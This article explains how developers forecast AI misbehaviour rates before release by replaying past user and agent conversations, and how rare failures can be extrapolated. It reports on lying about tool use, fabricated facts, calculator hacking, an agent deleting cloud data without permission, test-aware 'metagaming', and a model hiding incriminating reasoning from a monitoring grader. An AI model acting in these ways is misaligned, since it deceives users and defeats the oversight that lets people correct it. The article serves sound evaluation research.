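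Replays predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than Challenging Prompts did. Among disallowed-content rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 alone, replays were right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two.

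Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, replays were right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Developers also don't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the replays' result over all 27 cases, including small changes, is closer to the accuracy they could count on. Replays were right in 20 of those cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16.

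### Better than assuming that nothing changes?

According to OpenAI, the forecasts had a median error of 1.5×. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others, and any sensible forecast would reflect that.

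Forecasting that the new model will behave exactly like the old one takes much less compute than replaying conversations. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply that this forecast also had a median error of about 1.5×. Its worst error was about 5×, while the replays' worst error was 21×, for calculator hacking. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours.

Williams and colleagues had registered a statistical test of this comparison in advance. It gives each forecast *p* a penalty based on how improbable *p* made the result:

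*penalty = −[ K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p) ] ÷ N*

Here *K* is the number of real replies, out of *N*, that showed the misbehaviour. The average penalty was slightly higher for the replays than for assuming no change (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that replays are more accurate overall. The replays predicted lying about tools much better than the no-change assumption did, but this was outweighed by their worse predictions for fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

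The paper gives more weight to the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Replays came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of them. But this selection disadvantages the no-change forecast, which is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in each case. Among the other nine misbehaviours, replays came closer in three.

A second registered test compared replays with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. Replays were more accurate for six of nine misbehaviours, and the difference in average penalty was just significant (p = 0.047). The researchers had registered their first forecasts around the time of the release and replaced them on April 20, after improving the simulation but before looking at the results. They then found two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured their method. Correcting them raised the p-value from 0.006, and they say the final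 figure shouldn't count as confirmation.

Still, a forecast of no change cannot warn developers that a failure will become more common. Lying about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and the replays predicted this almost exactly. But they also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half and calculator hacking by more than four-fifths, and both rose. A developer who had only the forecasts could not have known which one was accurate.

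Replays can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment that they know of in ChatGPT over these releases. Because it is a single example, and a fairly common misbehaviour, it is limited evidence that the search would catch others.

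### Two sources of error

After release, researchers can replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This lets them split the error of a forecast into two factors:

*forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay of new conversations ÷ actual rate) × (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations)*

The first factor would be 1 if the simulation reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, and the second would be 1 if the mix of conversations had stayed the same. Most of the largest errors came from the first factor. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected.

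The second factor may be harder to control. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, so people probably used them in similar ways. If the bank's new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, last month's conversations will contain few requests for payments, and replaying more of them won't fix that. Fraudsters may also change their messages once they learn which ones work on the new model. Rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they did between one release and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would reduce this error.

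In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still found a median error of 1.5× when it replayed a model's own conversations. It now replays the same conversations with both the old and new models, so some of the simulation's errors cancel out. Using this method, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

The same card describes a case where the final step failed. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.4's user conversations and published the resulting estimates. By July the simulation had changed so much that the company could no longer compare those estimates fairly with what happened.

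### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, can make test results look too good. OpenAI says it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model during one training run.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also searched it for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model's work.

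| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Purpose-built tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that looked like tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

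This is probably the clearest advantage of replays, but the experiment was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model reads its predecessor's replies and might notice that it didn't write them. Replays also have this advantage mainly over tests that people write from scratch. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations too, and OpenAI says many of its own tests avoid the problem for that reason.

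### Replaying an agent's work

Agent sessions are harder to replay because each step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used the coding agent Codex. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

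To test the result, they showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% when it had all of it. A judge would pick the simulated one about 50% of the time if it couldn't tell the two apart, but also if it was careless. The researchers tried to guard against this by improving the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, it picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

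In the July card, OpenAI also partly checks a forecast about agent behavior. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users would object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its own employees' use. The company cautions that this is weak evidence about other customers, who use the agent differently.

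OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the card also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the grader relied on that reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

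### Forecasting what the grader will flag

The forecast and the "actual" rate both come from an automated grader, which for the ChatGPT forecasts was GPT-5 Thinking. Using the same grader for both makes the comparison consistent, but it can also hide the grader's mistakes.

Suppose that 10 replies in 100,000 contain invented account details, and that the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 20 others. It will report 30 both in the replay and after release, so the forecast will look perfect even though two-thirds of the flags are false. If the true rate then doubles to 20, the grader will report 40, so a doubling will look like a rise of one third. If the grader can't detect some kind of failure at all, it will report zero both times, and the forecast will again look accurate however often that failure occurs.

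Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that these may be imperfect. According to the July card, the grader for fabricated facts is known to raise more false alarms. The bank could audit a random sample of replies, as it could with cheques, but its staff would have to read a great many unflagged replies to find rare failures.

### Old public conversations for outside researchers

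Private conversations are the best material for replays, but developers, for good reasons, don't share them. WildChat is a public substitute containing about a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Users got free access to the models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether these old conversations can predict how newer models behave. They replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They used as ground truth the rates that the same grader found in at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

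The WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They also gave some indication of which models misbehaved more. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each misbehaviour, the WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Williams and colleagues, using three of the models, found an average error of 2.44× for WildChat and 1.75× for recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

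An outside team could use WildChat to find out roughly which failures are common in any chatbot it can send messages to, and sometimes which of two chatbots is worse. The team usually can't see the model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6× to 4.0× for deception and similar misbehaviour, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model was unsure about.

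WildChat is much less useful for predicting agents' failures. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents' work as for the others. A few extreme errors probably dominate that average, since it is hard to reconcile with the 3.6× above.

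GPT-5.4 also judged replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Neither ranking was checked against failures in use, so they may agree because both reflect a model's general quality. GPT-5.4 is also an OpenAI model, and it was judging OpenAI's products against competitors' products. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

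Outsiders can run these replays, but they can't check the forecasts, because only the developer knows the real rates. Nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models, and it may suit OpenAI's better because the conversations came from people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's ground truth also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. The company published some results unfavourable to its own method, which makes the rest more credible, but other developers would need to run the same comparison on their own records.

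### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million messages. A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case, yet a service that handled a billion messages a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before anyone has seen one. Instead of recording whether a query caused a failure, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply to that query will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 10,000 tries would normally count as safe, but its elicitation probability is still higher than that of a query that fails once in a billion. If the queries in use have elicitation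 probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*, which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that score at least as high.
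3. Fit a straight line, *log(share) = aψ + b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*. This gives *ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a*, and the forecast for the worst of *n* queries is *p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))*.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that −log *p(n)* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, a factor of two in this invented example.

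| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that triggers a failure about one time in ten.

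Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

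These figures measure the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key ingredient. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether some query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

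The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope and greatly change the forecast. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the system receives in use, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when this assumption fails. They suggest building the test set from past use, which would combine their method with replays. The bank could estimate an elicitation probability for each of last month's conversations instead of generating one reply to each.

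That would take a lot of computing, as Jones and colleagues needed 100 to 500 replies per query in the experiment with whole replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to make such estimates with less computing and uses them to forecast the risk from new queries. The paper tests these forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, using 30% of them to forecast the risk from the other 70%. This extrapolates to little more than twice as many queries, whereas the bank would need to extrapolate from thousands of conversations to millions.
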